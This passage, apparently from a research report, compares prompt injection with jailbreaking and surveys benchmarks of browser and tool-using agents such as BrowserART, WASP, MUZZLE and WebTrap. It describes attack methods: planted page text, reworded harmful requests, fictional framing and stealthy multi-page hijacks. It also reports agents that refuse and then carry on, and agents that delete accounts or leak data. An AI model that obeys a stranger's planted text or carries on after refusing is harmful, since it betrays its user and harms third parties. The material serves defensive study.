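In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C argues that language models have no such cure. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to give it less weight, but the underlying technology doesn't distinguish data from instructions. Someone who expects a fix as complete as the parameterised query may therefore build a product that is unsafe without one.

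David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that a less privileged party tricks into using them on its behalf. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks they can only limit what a confusable model can do. One proposal, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is to give a model that handles a party's text only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email could not then forward the user's tax documents, however persuasive the email was.

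The two uses of the SQL injection comparison are compatible. Willison used it to explain how the attack works, and David C objects to expecting that it can be prevented the same way. The NCSC's argument applies to the model but not to every part of a browser. Stricter parsing in the Atlas address bar, for example, would be a conventional fix, as parameterised queries are for SQL injection.

When someone jailbreaks a chatbot, the model correctly identifies who is asking but fulfills a request it should have declined. The database and deputy analogies therefore don't fit jailbreaking well. The user doesn't need to disguise data as an instruction, because the model is supposed to treat their message as a request, and they don't borrow anyone else's privileges.

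### A formal definition of prompt injection

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, put the difference in terms of tasks. A user has a target task *t*, made up of an instruction *sᵗ* and some data *xᵗ*. In their example, a hiring manager asks whether an applicant has three years' experience with a programming tool, and the data is the applicant's CV. The application joins the two and gives them to the model *f*, so that without an attack the user receives

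*f*(*sᵗ* ⊕ *xᵗ*),

where ⊕ means putting one text after the other. The attacker has a different task in mind, the injected task *e*, with its own instruction *sᵉ* and data *xᵉ*. The attacker can't touch the manager's question but can alter the CV. Writing *x̃* for the altered data, the user now receives

*f*(*sᵗ* ⊕ *x̃*).

Under their definition, a prompt injection attack modifies the data so that the application performs the injected task instead of the target task. In this example, the manager would read "yes" regardless of the applicant's experience.

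In a jailbreak, the attacker rewords a request that the model refused as unsafe until the model performs the same task. An injection attack instead replaces the task with another, which can be safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested only ordinary tasks, such as correcting grammar, detecting spam and summarising. Each of their seven tasks served in turn as the target task and as the injected task.

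The terms are still in use. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing attacks and defences, describes prevention as keeping the model on its target task when the context contains an injected prompt. But Liu and colleagues had in mind simple applications with one instruction and one block of data, and their definition fits browser assistants poorly in at least two ways. First, an assistant can finish the user's summary and also forward a document, so the injected task is added to the target task without replacing it. NIST covers this case by describing an agent that performs an attacker's task "instead of (or in addition to)" the user's. Second, the definition assumes that the attacker can't change the instruction, but a link that fills in the prompt changes it. The definition therefore excludes CometJacking and the address-bar attack, although a stranger's words redirected the assistant in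 both.

### Barred actions and unwanted actions

A simpler contrast covers those cases. Let *a* be what the model does, whether it writes an answer or clicks a button. Let *F* be the set of outputs and actions that the developer bars to everyone, such as help with building a weapon, and let *g* be the user's goal. Then:

- A jailbreak succeeds when crafted wording leads to an *a* that lies in *F*.
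- A third party's redirection succeeds when that party's wording leads to an *a* that does not serve *g*, even if *a* lies outside *F*.

An action counts as redirection or jailbreaking only if the wording caused it. In Vardanyan's calendar test, Atlas spent minutes failing to pick a date. Its clicks didn't serve the user's goal, but nobody had attacked it, so the failure was neither redirection nor jailbreaking.

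Suppose a shopkeeper has an invoice open and tells the assistant to "forward this invoice to that address", which belongs to her bookkeeper. The assistant sends it. A year later, she has changed bookkeepers and asks the assistant only to summarise an invoice, but her old bookkeeper has put the same sentence in a note on the page so he can keep track of the business. If the assistant obeys the note, the old bookkeeper has hijacked it. The words, the invoice and the address can all be identical in the two cases, and forwarding an invoice is not in *F* in either case.

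A rule about content takes in *a* and returns "allow" or "block". Since *a* is the same in both cases, the rule must return the same answer. If it allows the action, the old bookkeeper gets the invoice, and if it blocks the action, the shopkeeper can't send her own paperwork. A cleverer rule of the same kind, or one trained on more examples, has the same problem, because *a* doesn't contain the fact that separates the cases.

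Real attacks may rarely look so innocent, and a filter that flags unfamiliar addresses or strangely worded requests will catch some hijacks. But the filter infers the user's goal from the action, so it will sometimes be wrong. For example, it could flag a shopkeeper who sends invoices to an unfamiliar address because it belongs to a newly hired bookkeeper.

Liu and colleagues tested a detector that checks whether the model's response is a valid answer to the user's task. With GPT-4, it missed 15% to 17% of attacks when the user's task was a classification, such as spam or not spam, because most injected tasks produced some other kind of answer. It missed all of them when the user had asked for a summary or a grammar correction, where a valid answer is hard to define. It was also ineffective when the attacker wanted the wrong label in the same classification, because "not spam" is a valid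 answer and doesn't show whether the message's author dictated it.

To decide whether to follow an instruction, the assistant has to consider the action, its source and the user's request together. Obeying only text labelled as the user's would settle the invoice case, but the shopkeeper might say, "Do what the bookkeeper's email asks." The request in the email is then a proper instruction, even though it comes from a page, because she has authorised the assistant to follow it. How far that authorisation extends is a matter of judgement. It presumably covers forwarding one invoice, but it may not cover forwarding every invoice since 2019.

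A content rule is the right kind of rule against jailbreaks because developers define *F* largely by content. They may define its limits poorly, and models may fail to follow them, but the material is barred no matter who asks for it. The table compares the typical cases.

| | Jailbreak of a chat model | Third party's redirection of a browser assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the words | Usually the user | Someone other than the user or developer, through a page, an email or a link |
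| Who is harmed | Usually other people, if the user acts on the answer | Usually the user |
| Which boundary fails | The model's refusal of barred content | The separation between the user's authority and a stranger's text |
| Is the act forbidden in itself? | Yes | Often not |

Some attacks fit neither definition. A customer might persuade a shop's assistant to reveal its internal instructions or approve a refund that the shop's rules don't allow. The action serves the customer's goal, and it isn't barred to everyone, because a member of staff could properly do the same thing. This is direct prompt injection, with the shop as the victim. To describe it, we also need the set of things that the developer allows this particular user to do. Liu and colleagues likewise set aside attacks in which a malicious user targets the application itself.

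### Hard cases

**A user pastes a stranger's text.** The published definitions don't fit the address-bar attack well. NIST calls an attack direct only when the main user is the attacker, but it ties indirect injection to control of a resource that the model takes in, which doesn't naturally describe a string the user pasted. Asking what the user wanted gives a clearer answer. The user wanted to visit a link, and the stranger's wording made the assistant do something else, so this was redirection. It wasn't a jailbreak, because opening a website is not in *F*.

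Someone who copies a known jailbreak from a forum into a chatbot is using a stranger's text, but this is still jailbreaking because they know what the text is for and want the result. Who wrote the text therefore matters less than whether the user shares its purpose. An intermediate case is a user who pastes in a long set of instructions for drafting letters without noticing a line that tells the assistant to send a copy elsewhere. The user intends most of the text but not that line, yet all of it is labeled as coming from the user.

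**A page uses a fictional frame.** NIST's taxonomy lists role-play as a jailbreaking technique, and Real Python notes that the categories overlap when text planted by an attacker carries jailbreak framing. BioShocking, which uses a game that rewards wrong answers, is an example. It persuades the assistant the way a jailbreak does, but as in an indirect injection, a third party writes the text and the user is the victim. Whether the outcome also counts as a jailbreak depends on what the developer includes in *F*. If users may ask the assistant to copy login details from their own files, the copying is outside *F*, and the attack is redirection that uses a jailbreaking technique. If the developer bars copying login details for everyone, the same attack is also a jailbreak. The techniques may work for both redirection and jailbreaking for the same reason, since research that Willison discusses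 attributes such failures to "role confusion" inside the model.

**A user asks the assistant to do harm.** Suppose a user tells a browser assistant to post threats on a neighbour's business page, and rewords the request until the model complies. Nobody else is directing the assistant. Protections that compare its actions with the user's request won't flag anything, because the actions match the request. Asking the user to confirm the post won't help either, because the user will say yes. The neighbour has to rely on the model's refusal or on another limit that the user can't waive.

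This is an ordinary jailbreak, but it differs from one in a chat window because the browser assistant posts the threat from the user's account, while a chatbot only writes it and leaves the user to send it. The boundaries of *F* are also harder to draw for actions than for text. A threatening paragraph is recognisable, but typing in a box and pressing "submit" are routine actions that become harmful only through what the text says and whom it reaches. To make the assistant refuse, a developer has to train it to judge the whole course of action, including the parts that would be harmless on their own.

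## Experiments in which the user's own request is the attack

A user who wants a browser assistant to do harm has to get past its refusal training. Developers designed that training largely for chat, where the immediate result of a failure is harmful text. To test whether it still works when a model can act, researchers have given models the same harmful requests in a chat window and in a browser and compared how often the models comply.

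### Chat jailbreaks and their proposed causes

The best-known jailbreak techniques date from 2022 and 2023, when chatbots were the main target. In a persona jailbreak, the user tells the model to play a character who is free of the model's usual rules. Users can also present the request as fiction, such as a film script, or reword it so that it no longer resembles the requests the model has learned to refuse. A program creates optimised strings by repeatedly altering a string of characters and keeping the changes that make the model more likely to comply. The resulting strings usually look like gibberish.

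In 2023, Alexander Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of successful jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak makes these aims conflict in a way that leads the model to follow the instruction. The second is mismatched generalisation. Refusal training covers far fewer kinds of input than the enormous range of text a model learns from, so the model may understand a harmful request in an unusual form but not refuse it.

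Most of the wordings from those years no longer work, because developers train new models against published jailbreaks. Fictional framing has remained more effective. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the remaining failures in several areas of chat testing were concentrated in requests presented as a mock-up, a story or role-play. Models can learn to fulfil part of such a request instead of accepting or refusing all of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, describes a request for a scene in a novel about a deceptive phone call on polling locations. The model worked on the scene but left out the caller's script, explaining that the script would work just as well outside the novel.

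### BrowserART

Mismatched generalisation suggests that refusals learned in chat may not carry over to browser assistants, because a request that arrives with a web page and a list of actions looks little like a chat. Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, tested refusals in this setting with BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful browser tasks, each with a matching chat version. In one pair, the chat task is to write an email persuading someone to share their social security number, and the browser task is to write such an email to a particular address.

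In 47 of the tasks, the harm lies in text that the agent writes and sends or posts. In the other 53, it lies in a series of actions, such as clicking the same advertisement repeatedly to commit click fraud, where one click would be harmless. The researchers built 40 imitation websites, which covered 77 tasks, so that no agent could post to a real social network. For the other 23 tasks, the agents started from Google Search or from sites without real users, and the researchers watched in case they had to step in.

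The researchers tested eight models from 2024 in OpenHands, an open-source harness that gives the model a page's accessibility tree. Each agent could take at most ten steps. They checked that every agent could complete ten harmless tasks, so that inability to do a task would not be mistaken for refusal.

Kumar and colleagues counted a task against the agent if it attempted the harm, whether or not the attempt would have worked. For 90 tasks, GPT-4o judged the text the agent had typed or its list of actions. For the other ten, a program counted actions, checking, for example, whether the agent had tried more than three times to log in to someone's account. When the researchers checked GPT-4o's judgments, they found mistakes in both directions, though not enough, in their view, to change the main result.

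Some models refused far less often as browser agents than as chatbots. GPT-4o complied with 12% of the requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. These requests were not jailbreaks, because the user had worded them plainly. The model's refusal training worked much less well in the browser. GPT-4-turbo showed a similarly large drop in refusals, while Claude Opus 3 and Llama 3.1 showed the smallest drops.

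Some agents refused and then went ahead anyway. One wrote twice that it couldn't assist and then clicked the search button. When a user asked an agent running on o1-preview to get past the security question on another person's account, it refused several times and then looked for a different question it could answer. A chatbot that refuses normally does nothing more until the user writes again, but in these runs the harness started another round after the refusal, which gave the model another chance to comply.

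Repeated rounds could lower the measured refusal rate even if the model were just as cautious in each one. If a model refuses 95% of the time in each round, independently of the others, the chance that it fails to refuse at least once in ten rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. This is only an illustration, because real rounds are not independent: the model can read its earlier refusals in the interaction history.

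### Rewriting the refused requests

Kumar and colleagues then tried chat jailbreaks on the agents. Several of the researchers rewrote the requests by hand, and they used these rewrites only on tasks that an agent had refused when asked directly. The number after rewriting therefore includes the tasks the agent had already attempted. If an agent attempted *d* of the 100 tasks on direct request and *h* after rewriting, the share of refusals that the rewrites overturned is

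(*h* − *d*) / (100 − *d*).

For GPT-4o this is (98 − 74) / (100 − 74), or 24 of 26.

| Model behind the agent | Attempted on direct request | Attempted after human rewrites | Refusals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 13 | 63 | 50 of 87 (57%) |
| o1-mini | 24 | 84 | 60 of 76 (79%) |
| GPT-4o | 74 | 98 | 24 of 26 (92%) |
| GPT-4-turbo | 67 | 99 | 32 of 33 (97%) |
| Claude Opus 3 | 11 | 40 | 29 of 89 (33%) |
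| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 22 | 70 | 48 of 78 (62%) |
| Gemini 1.5 | 25 | 65 | 40 of 75 (53%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 10 | 73 | 63 of 90 (70%) |

GPT-4o was easier to jailbreak than Opus 3, even though attempts rose by similar amounts (24 for GPT-4o and 29 for Opus 3). GPT-4o had initially refused only 26 requests, presumably the most blatant in the set, and it went on to attempt nearly all of them. Opus 3 had initially refused almost every request, including the milder ones, and it still refused 60 of those 89.

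A model that refuses plain requests may still comply with cleverly worded ones. Llama 3.1 had the best record of refusing direct requests, but clever wording eliminated 70% of its refusals. Gemini 1.5 refused fewer direct requests but lost a smaller share of its refusals. A developer who tested only direct requests would have wrongly ranked Llama 3.1 as more resistant than Gemini 1.5 to a determined user.

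The automated attacks were weaker on the whole. The researchers tested two types of optimised string, using the same string of each type for every task. One of the strings had been developed on smaller models. The better one raised GPT-4o's attempts from 74 to 89 but Opus 3's only from 11 to 14. A fixed preface claiming the agent was in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, brought GPT-4o to 94 and had no effect on Opus 3. An attacker with more computing power could search for a string suited to each task, so automated attacks could probably do better than these results.

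The rewrites show that chat techniques work on browser agents. They don't show that the techniques work better there than in chat, because the comparison between chatbot and agent used direct requests, not rewrites. The rewrites also depended on the skill and patience of the people who wrote them.

### Looking for the cause

A browser agent differs from a chatbot in several ways, and Kumar and colleagues ran two controls to separate their effects. In one, they put the code of a long Wikipedia page, almost 25,000 tokens, before each chat request. Gemini complied more often, but the other models did not. In the other, they gave the models the browser versions of the requests and some dummy tools, such as one for sending email, without the full agent. The models refused about as reliably as they did in chat.

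The tool control also makes it unlikely that rewording the chat requests for a browser caused the drop, since the models still refused the reworded requests. The remaining explanation is the combination of page, tools, history and repeated rounds. Kumar and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers had included too few harmful browser tasks in refusal training, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. A direct test would add such tasks to one model's refusal training, leave them out of another's, and compare the two as agents. The researchers also suggest that refusal training used mostly short inputs, but their Wikipedia control makes it unlikely that length alone caused the drop for most of the models.

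Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, approached the same problem by building up an agent part by part. They started with GPT-4o alone and added the components of OpenHands, using ten harmful requests and running each three times. People graded most of the results on a scale that separated a clear refusal from a refusal followed by action, and both from a completed harmful task. Converted from percentages to runs, the main results were:

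| Configuration | Clear refusals out of 30 | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 30 | Could not act |
| With the user's request also in the system prompt | 28 | Could not act |
| With actions chosen one step at a time as well | 22 | Could not act |
| Full agent, with pages and action history, on imitation sites | 16 | 10 |
| Full agent on real sites | 3 | 1 |

The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, so putting the user's request there gives it more authority than the user has. Chiang and colleagues argue that refusal training doesn't prepare models for harmful requests in that position. The effect they call significant is a difference of two runs out of 30, and both could have come from the same request. The later drops in refusals, of six runs each, are somewhat better evidence. Refusals fell by three when the model planned all its actions in advance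 and by six when it chose them step by step, which fits the idea that a model fails to recognize a harmful purpose when it considers one click at a time.

The components also interact. Adding a list of available actions made no difference when the request was only in the user's message, but it lowered refusals when the request was also in the system prompt. The drop in refusals attributed to each component therefore depends partly on the order in which Chiang and colleagues added them. The experiment helps identify which components to examine, but ten requests and one model are too few to determine how much each contributes.

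OpenHands also paraphrases the user's request before acting on it, which can make a harmful request sound milder. When Chiang and colleagues turned off the paraphrasing, clear refusals rose from 16 to 20, but the agent still completed ten harmful tasks. The extra refusals evidently came in runs that would have failed anyway.

On real sites, shown in the last row of the table, the agent clearly refused only three times. This contradicted the researchers' expectation that imitation sites might make an agent more lenient, as fiction does, because the model could tell that nothing was real. The agent completed just one harmful task on the real sites, apparently because their pages were too complicated for it to navigate, a limitation that would not protect against a more capable model. This is a reason not to read BrowserART's 74% as the share of tasks in which GPT-4o would have caused harm,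 since an agent that attempts a task on an imitation site may fail to complete it on a real one.

### Models with tools but no browser

The drop in refusals also appears outside browsers. AgentHarm, a benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues, gives an agent harmful tasks and the tools to carry them out. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that Mistral Large 2 reached a harm score of 82.2% on direct requests, without any jailbreak. The score measures how much of the harmful work the agent does, so it is not directly comparable with BrowserART's count of attempts.

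In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) used AgentHarm requests to test how refusals change as models move from talking to acting. They tested eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, under increasingly agent-like conditions. Instructions encouraging tool use made little difference when no tools were present. All eight models refused less often when tools were present, even though the researchers had told them to reply in conversation. Refusals fell further when the researchers told the models to carry out the request.

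The total drop in refusal rate from ordinary conversation to acting through tools ranged from 15.5 percentage points for Gemma 4 12B to 84.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama model refused 94% of requests in conversation, 40% to 55% once it had tools (depending on its standing instructions), and 10% when told to act. Telling a model to act might add to the pressure that Wei and colleagues called competing objectives, although the refusal rates alone can't establish that.

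This conflicts with the BrowserART control in which tools alone changed little. The difference may come from the models. Kumar and colleagues used large models, mostly from commercial developers. Their Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, while the Llama models Rodríguez and colleagues tested had 8 and 70 billion. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3 32B lost more refusals than Qwen3 8B. Rodríguez and colleagues also scored the two conditions differently. They had another model judge the conversational replies, but when tools were available, they looked for calls to the harmful tools.

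Crafted wording widened the difference between conversation and tool use. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model had refused in both settings and searched for optimised strings that would break each refusal. They succeeded more often, and in fewer steps, when the model was acting through tools. Their experiment includes the comparison that BrowserART lacked for its rewritten requests, but it tests tool calls rather than a browser.

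### Refusals in 2026

Whether the gap between chatbot and agent has narrowed since BrowserART depends on the model. Anthropic's tests come closest to a current answer. The company gives each model 112 malicious tasks on a sandboxed computer, covering surveillance, harmful content and large-scale abuse, and it separately measures how often the model replies harmlessly to harmful chat requests. Anthropic published these figures in July 2026:

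| Model | Harmless replies in chat | Malicious computer-use tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 81.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 84.68% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 85.71% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 93.75% |

The columns differ by almost 16 points for Opus 4.8 and under 3 for Opus 5. Opus 5 did slightly worse than Opus 4.8 in chat, so the smaller gap comes from better refusals on the computer, mainly of requests to compile information about private individuals or produce fraudulent documents.

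The two columns use different requests, unlike BrowserART's matched pairs. A chat reply can also be harmless without being a refusal, which favours the chat column. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so the rates apply to the models themselves, not to Claude in Chrome as customers use it.

The improvement did not carry over to Anthropic's next release. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the same 112 tasks, the same rate as Mythos 5. The amount of progress since 2024 also depends on the starting point. Today's Claude models look far safer than GPT-4o, which attempted 74 of BrowserART's tasks. But Claude Opus 3 attempted only 11, and its successors' refusal rates of 82% to 94% on a different test are not clearly better.

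Tests by researchers other than the developers are less reassuring. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that open-source models almost never refused to misuse the phone. GPT-5.4, at its medium setting, refused most often, but it refused only 51.3% of tasks in its best category, harassment and abuse, and 41.7% in online fraud and scams. The other commercial agents mostly reacted to openly malicious requests, such as threats, and seldom to tasks in which an ordinary-looking action served a harmful purpose.

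The phone study counted a refusal at any point in a task, and refusals were much more common over a full run than at the first step. Extra rounds can therefore make an agent safer as well as less safe, because it may recognise the harm only once the task is under way. BrowserART counted an attempt even if the agent had also refused. An agent that starts a task and then refuses to continue could pass the phone study's test but fail BrowserART's, so it is risky to compare their percentages.

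Agents built specially to operate computers may be worse at refusing than general models. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks whose harm was visible only on the screen, then repeated the tasks with a sentence describing the hazard added to the user's request. With that sentence, general models acted harmfully in 1.1% to 22.0% of cases, while two specialised open-weight agents, which barely responded to the warning, did so in 71.6% and 50.7%. Someone might mention a hazard without wanting the harm, so this is not quite a test of malicious users, but an agent that ignores a stated danger is unlikely to refuse a user who does want the harm.

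Chiang and colleagues' experiment suggested that the harness may matter as much as the model. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) found that agents built from a general model and a separate harness attempted at least about 95% of tasks, however much safety training the model had received. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the users' instructions were harmless in wording, and a task counted as attempted if the agent proceeded without refusing in any one of three runs.

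The gap looks small for Opus 5 but is still wide for the open-weight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested. Rerunning BrowserART's paired requests on current browser assistants would give a firmer estimate of the gap in products people use. The rerun would need to include rewritten requests as well as direct ones, since Llama 3.1 refused 90 direct requests but only 27 of those after they were rewritten. Claims of permission would be worth including among the rewrites, because a user can make one in a single sentence, and Anthropic found in its broader tests of behaviour that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

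## Experiments in which a web page carries the instructions

When the attack is text that a stranger has put on a web page, the assistant should ignore that text and finish the user's task, such as replying to a forum post. Refusal is the right response to a jailbreak, but here the user has asked for something harmless. Researchers therefore score separately whether the assistant completes the user's task and whether the attacker succeeds. If they scored only the attacker's success, an assistant that gave up on every page would look perfectly safe.

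In most of these experiments, researchers set up a copy of a website in a closed network, sign the assistant in and give it an easy task. They plant an instruction where an ordinary visitor could have written it, let the assistant run, and check the site to see whether it carried out the assigned task or the planted instruction.

### Starting to comply, and finishing

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) argued in *WASP* that earlier tests gave the attacker too much power. For example, someone who controls a shop's whole checkout page can collect card numbers without any help from an assistant. The attacker in WASP can only post and comment on a copy of GitLab, a site for software projects, and a copy of a forum like Reddit. The benchmark gives the attacker 21 goals, including deleting a project, making a profile public and changing an account's email address. Each goal is tested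 with two user tasks and two forms of planted text, for a total of 84 tests per agent. In the main results, the attacker knows what the user has asked for.

At the end of each run, a program checks whether the attacker's goal has been achieved. Separately, GPT-4o reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent ever left the user's task to pursue the attacker's.

Syros and colleagues drew a similar distinction in February 2026. Their system, MUZZLE, automatically attacks a web agent, analyzes the agent's actions and revises attacks that fail. They built it because earlier tests, including WASP, used attacks with fixed wording in hand-picked places. The table shows three of WASP's results alongside MUZZLE's results on an imitation forum, where the attacker wanted to delete the user's account, post a scam link or obtain the user's password.

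| Test | Model | Runs | Began to comply | Completed the attacker's aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASP | GPT-4o, page as text | 84 | 27 | 1 |
| WASP | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 84 | 45 | 3 |
| WASP | o1 | 84 | 72 | 14 |
| MUZZLE | GPT-4o | 15 | 12 | 7 |
| MUZZLE | GPT-4.1 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| MUZZLE | Qwen3-VL-32B | 15 | 9 | 9 |

In WASP, agents started following the attacker's instructions far more often than they finished the attacker's task. The researchers reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that it sometimes returned to the user's task, but often got lost and clicked on unrelated things while still trying to do what the attacker wanted. They called this "security through incompetence". If they are right, this protection will disappear as agents get better at using websites. The more capable o1 did finish the attacker's task more often.

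Incompetence doesn't explain everything, though. GPT-4o began to delete the user's account in all five of MUZZLE's runs but finished only once, and Syros and colleagues saw it abandon irreversible actions partway through. GPT-4.1 began and finished four times. Across the attacker's three aims on the forum, GPT-4o looks like the least resistant of the three models when counting attacks started, but the most resistant when counting attacks completed. With 15 runs per model that order could easily change, but the choice of score clearly matters. It also mattered for o1, which began to comply in 49 tests instead of 72 when Evtimov and colleagues put the description of the agent's abilities under a different role label, but completed the attacker's aim in 13 instead of 14.

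For a developer who wants to know whether a model can tell the user's instructions from a stranger's, the useful measure is how often the model starts following the stranger's instructions. How often it completes the attack matters more to users, although a partly completed attack can also do damage.

WASP also includes an early test of role labels, in which GPT-4o-mini received the page as a tool's output, the label with the least authority. The label evidently did not stop the model from acting on the page's instructions. It began to comply in 45 tests, compared with 29 when it received the page in the ordinary way. The comparison isn't clean, because the harness also changed how much the agent remembered, and the agent finished far fewer of the user's tasks.

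The harness also affects how often the agent completes the attack. On MUZZLE's imitation of a software repository, GPT-4o in the Browser Use harness began to comply in 11 of 15 runs and finished in 3. In another harness, Agent-E, it began in 9 and finished in 7. Agent-E splits the work between a model that plans and a model that operates the browser. The planner receives only a report of whether each step succeeded, so it can't detect that the other model is following the attacker's instructions.

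Syros and colleagues count 44 attacks, one for each successful run out of 100, so the same technique can be counted more than once. A run could include several attempts because MUZZLE revises attacks that fail. Some successful attacks crossed from one site to another. An agent that was supposed to ask about a classified advertisement deleted a table from a separate company database in two runs out of five. Another, working on a software project, signed in to the forum with stored login details and deleted the user's account there.

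### When the user's task succeeds as well

In *WebTrap*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied attacks in which the assistant leaves the user's task, does what the attacker wants, then returns and finishes the task. If the assistant didn't finish, the user could notice that something was missing, such as a forum reply they had asked for. The researchers assumed that the user doesn't watch the steps and sees only whether the task got done. Such a user won't notice a hijacking if the assistant completes both tasks, so the main measure of stealth was whether both succeeded in the same run.

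Separate averages can't supply this figure. Let *A* be the share of runs in which the attacker's aim succeeds and *U* the share in which the user's task does. The share in which both succeed, *B*, is then only known to satisfy

max(0, *A* + *U* − 1) ≤ *B* ≤ min(*A*, *U*).

On WebTrap's longest tasks, *A* was 57% and *U* was 81%, so *B* could have been between 38% and 57%. Counting run by run showed that *B* was 47.6%.

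The researchers extended WASP's sites so that the assistant had to work through six, eight or ten pages to answer the user's question. The main model was DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. WebTrap spreads its text over several pages, while the six earlier attacks used for comparison each start from one. These are the outcomes on the ten-page tasks, converted from percentages to runs:

| Outcome | WebTrap | Best earlier attack |
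|---|---|---|
| Both tasks completed | 60 | 22 |
| Only the attacker's aim completed | 12 | 11 |
| Only the user's task completed | 42 | 43 |
| Neither completed | 12 | 50 |
| Total runs | 126 | 126 |

WebTrap achieved the attacker's aim in 72 runs, and the assistant still finished the user's task in 60 of those (83%). In the 54 runs where the attack failed, the assistant finished the user's task 42 times (78%). A user who judged by the result could not have told the two groups apart. Someone overseeing thousands of tasks might have noticed the lower completion rate, since the same assistant finished about 95% of the long tasks when nobody attacked it.

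The earlier attack was stealthier than the comparison of 60 with 22 suggests. It achieved its aim in 33 runs, and the assistant also completed the user's task in 22 of them. WebTrap's lead therefore comes mainly from achieving the attacker's aim more often, and to a smaller extent from returning the assistant to the user's task. On the eight-page tasks, WebTrap achieved the attacker's aim in 63 runs, but the assistant finished the user's task in only 30 of those.

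The experiment did not test whether real people would notice that the assistant had been redirected. An assistant can finish the task and mention in its answer what else it did, or it can fail in a way that the user mistakes for an ordinary error. Whether people notice also depends on the type of harm, since they eventually discover that an account is gone but may never discover that somebody has a copy of their email.

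WebTrap's completion rates are high partly because Liu, Pan and colleagues simplified the controls that the attacker's aim required, so that an agent wouldn't count as safe merely because it couldn't operate them. Agents' incompetence lowered WASP's rates, so the two sets of rates aren't comparable. On seven other models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, at least 29% of runs included a step towards the attacker's aim.

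### One site's text, another site's data

WASP, MUZZLE and WebTrap used research harnesses, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested whether seven assistant products respect the same-origin policy. They ran the tests at the University of Washington in late January and early February 2026. Their test pages contained frames, which are windows in one page that display another, and the policy applies between a page and a frame from a different site.

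| Assistant | Read a frame from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed what the page asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas in agent mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Atlas without agent mode | No | Only with permission | Only with permission |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Brave Leo | No | No | No |
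| Copilot in Edge | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

An attacker needs an assistant that can both read a frame from another site and write on pages, and four of the seven browsers had one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the theft on only one of the four, Atlas in agent mode. There, an outer page obtained the contents of a frame, and a frame obtained the contents of the page around it. The second kind of theft is more worrying, because sensitive sites usually refuse to appear inside other people's pages, whereas many ordinary pages carry advertisements in frames.

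For Gemini, Claude and Comet, the researchers found the preconditions but no text that worked. They did not try very hard, since designing clever injections wasn't their purpose. In their basic test, the user told the assistant to follow the page's instructions. Atlas did, but the other three declined. Atlas's compliance is less damning than it sounds, because the user had given the page some authority. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection, though the paper describes the Atlas attack as a full proof of concept.

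The study is most useful for distinguishing what an assistant can't do from what it won't do. Firefox sent its model only the text of the outer page, so no wording could have made the model reveal what was in a frame. Claude could read the frame but declined to follow the page's instruction, which protects the user only as long as the model keeps declining. Claude could also run code inside pages and read passwords that the screen showed as dots. On their project page, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution against using Claude, although it behaved well in the basic test.

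Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the research, which found Microsoft's Edge to be among the more restricted browsers. However, Edge's assistant, Copilot, was the only one that read tabs from different sites without asking. Brave, Google and Microsoft discussed the findings with the researchers. Perplexity declined the report and Anthropic did not respond, according to a later account by the University of Washington.

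Wang and colleagues measured how often data crosses between sites by testing five agentic browsers in a benchmark called SOPBench. The user first has the assistant handle private information on one imitation site, such as a bank or an airline, and then gives it a harmless task on another, where an attacker has planted text. A run counts as a leak only if the assistant writes exactly the information the attacker specified. Atlas, running on GPT-5.5, leaked it in 99 of 150 runs. Comet did so in 92 of 150 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 100 of 150 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

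The type of page made a large difference. Atlas leaked the information in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker owned the form, but in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker could only post. Perhaps this is because a request for personal details looks normal on a form.

When the researchers removed the planted text and kept the same sequence of two sites, they saw no leaks, so the wording was the cause. But data did leak without an attacker when a page displayed another site in a frame. Asked to summarise the whole page and put the summary in a text box on it, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied the framed site's private data into the box in every run. This leak isn't redirection, because nobody crafted any wording to cause it.

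### A competition with 464 attackers

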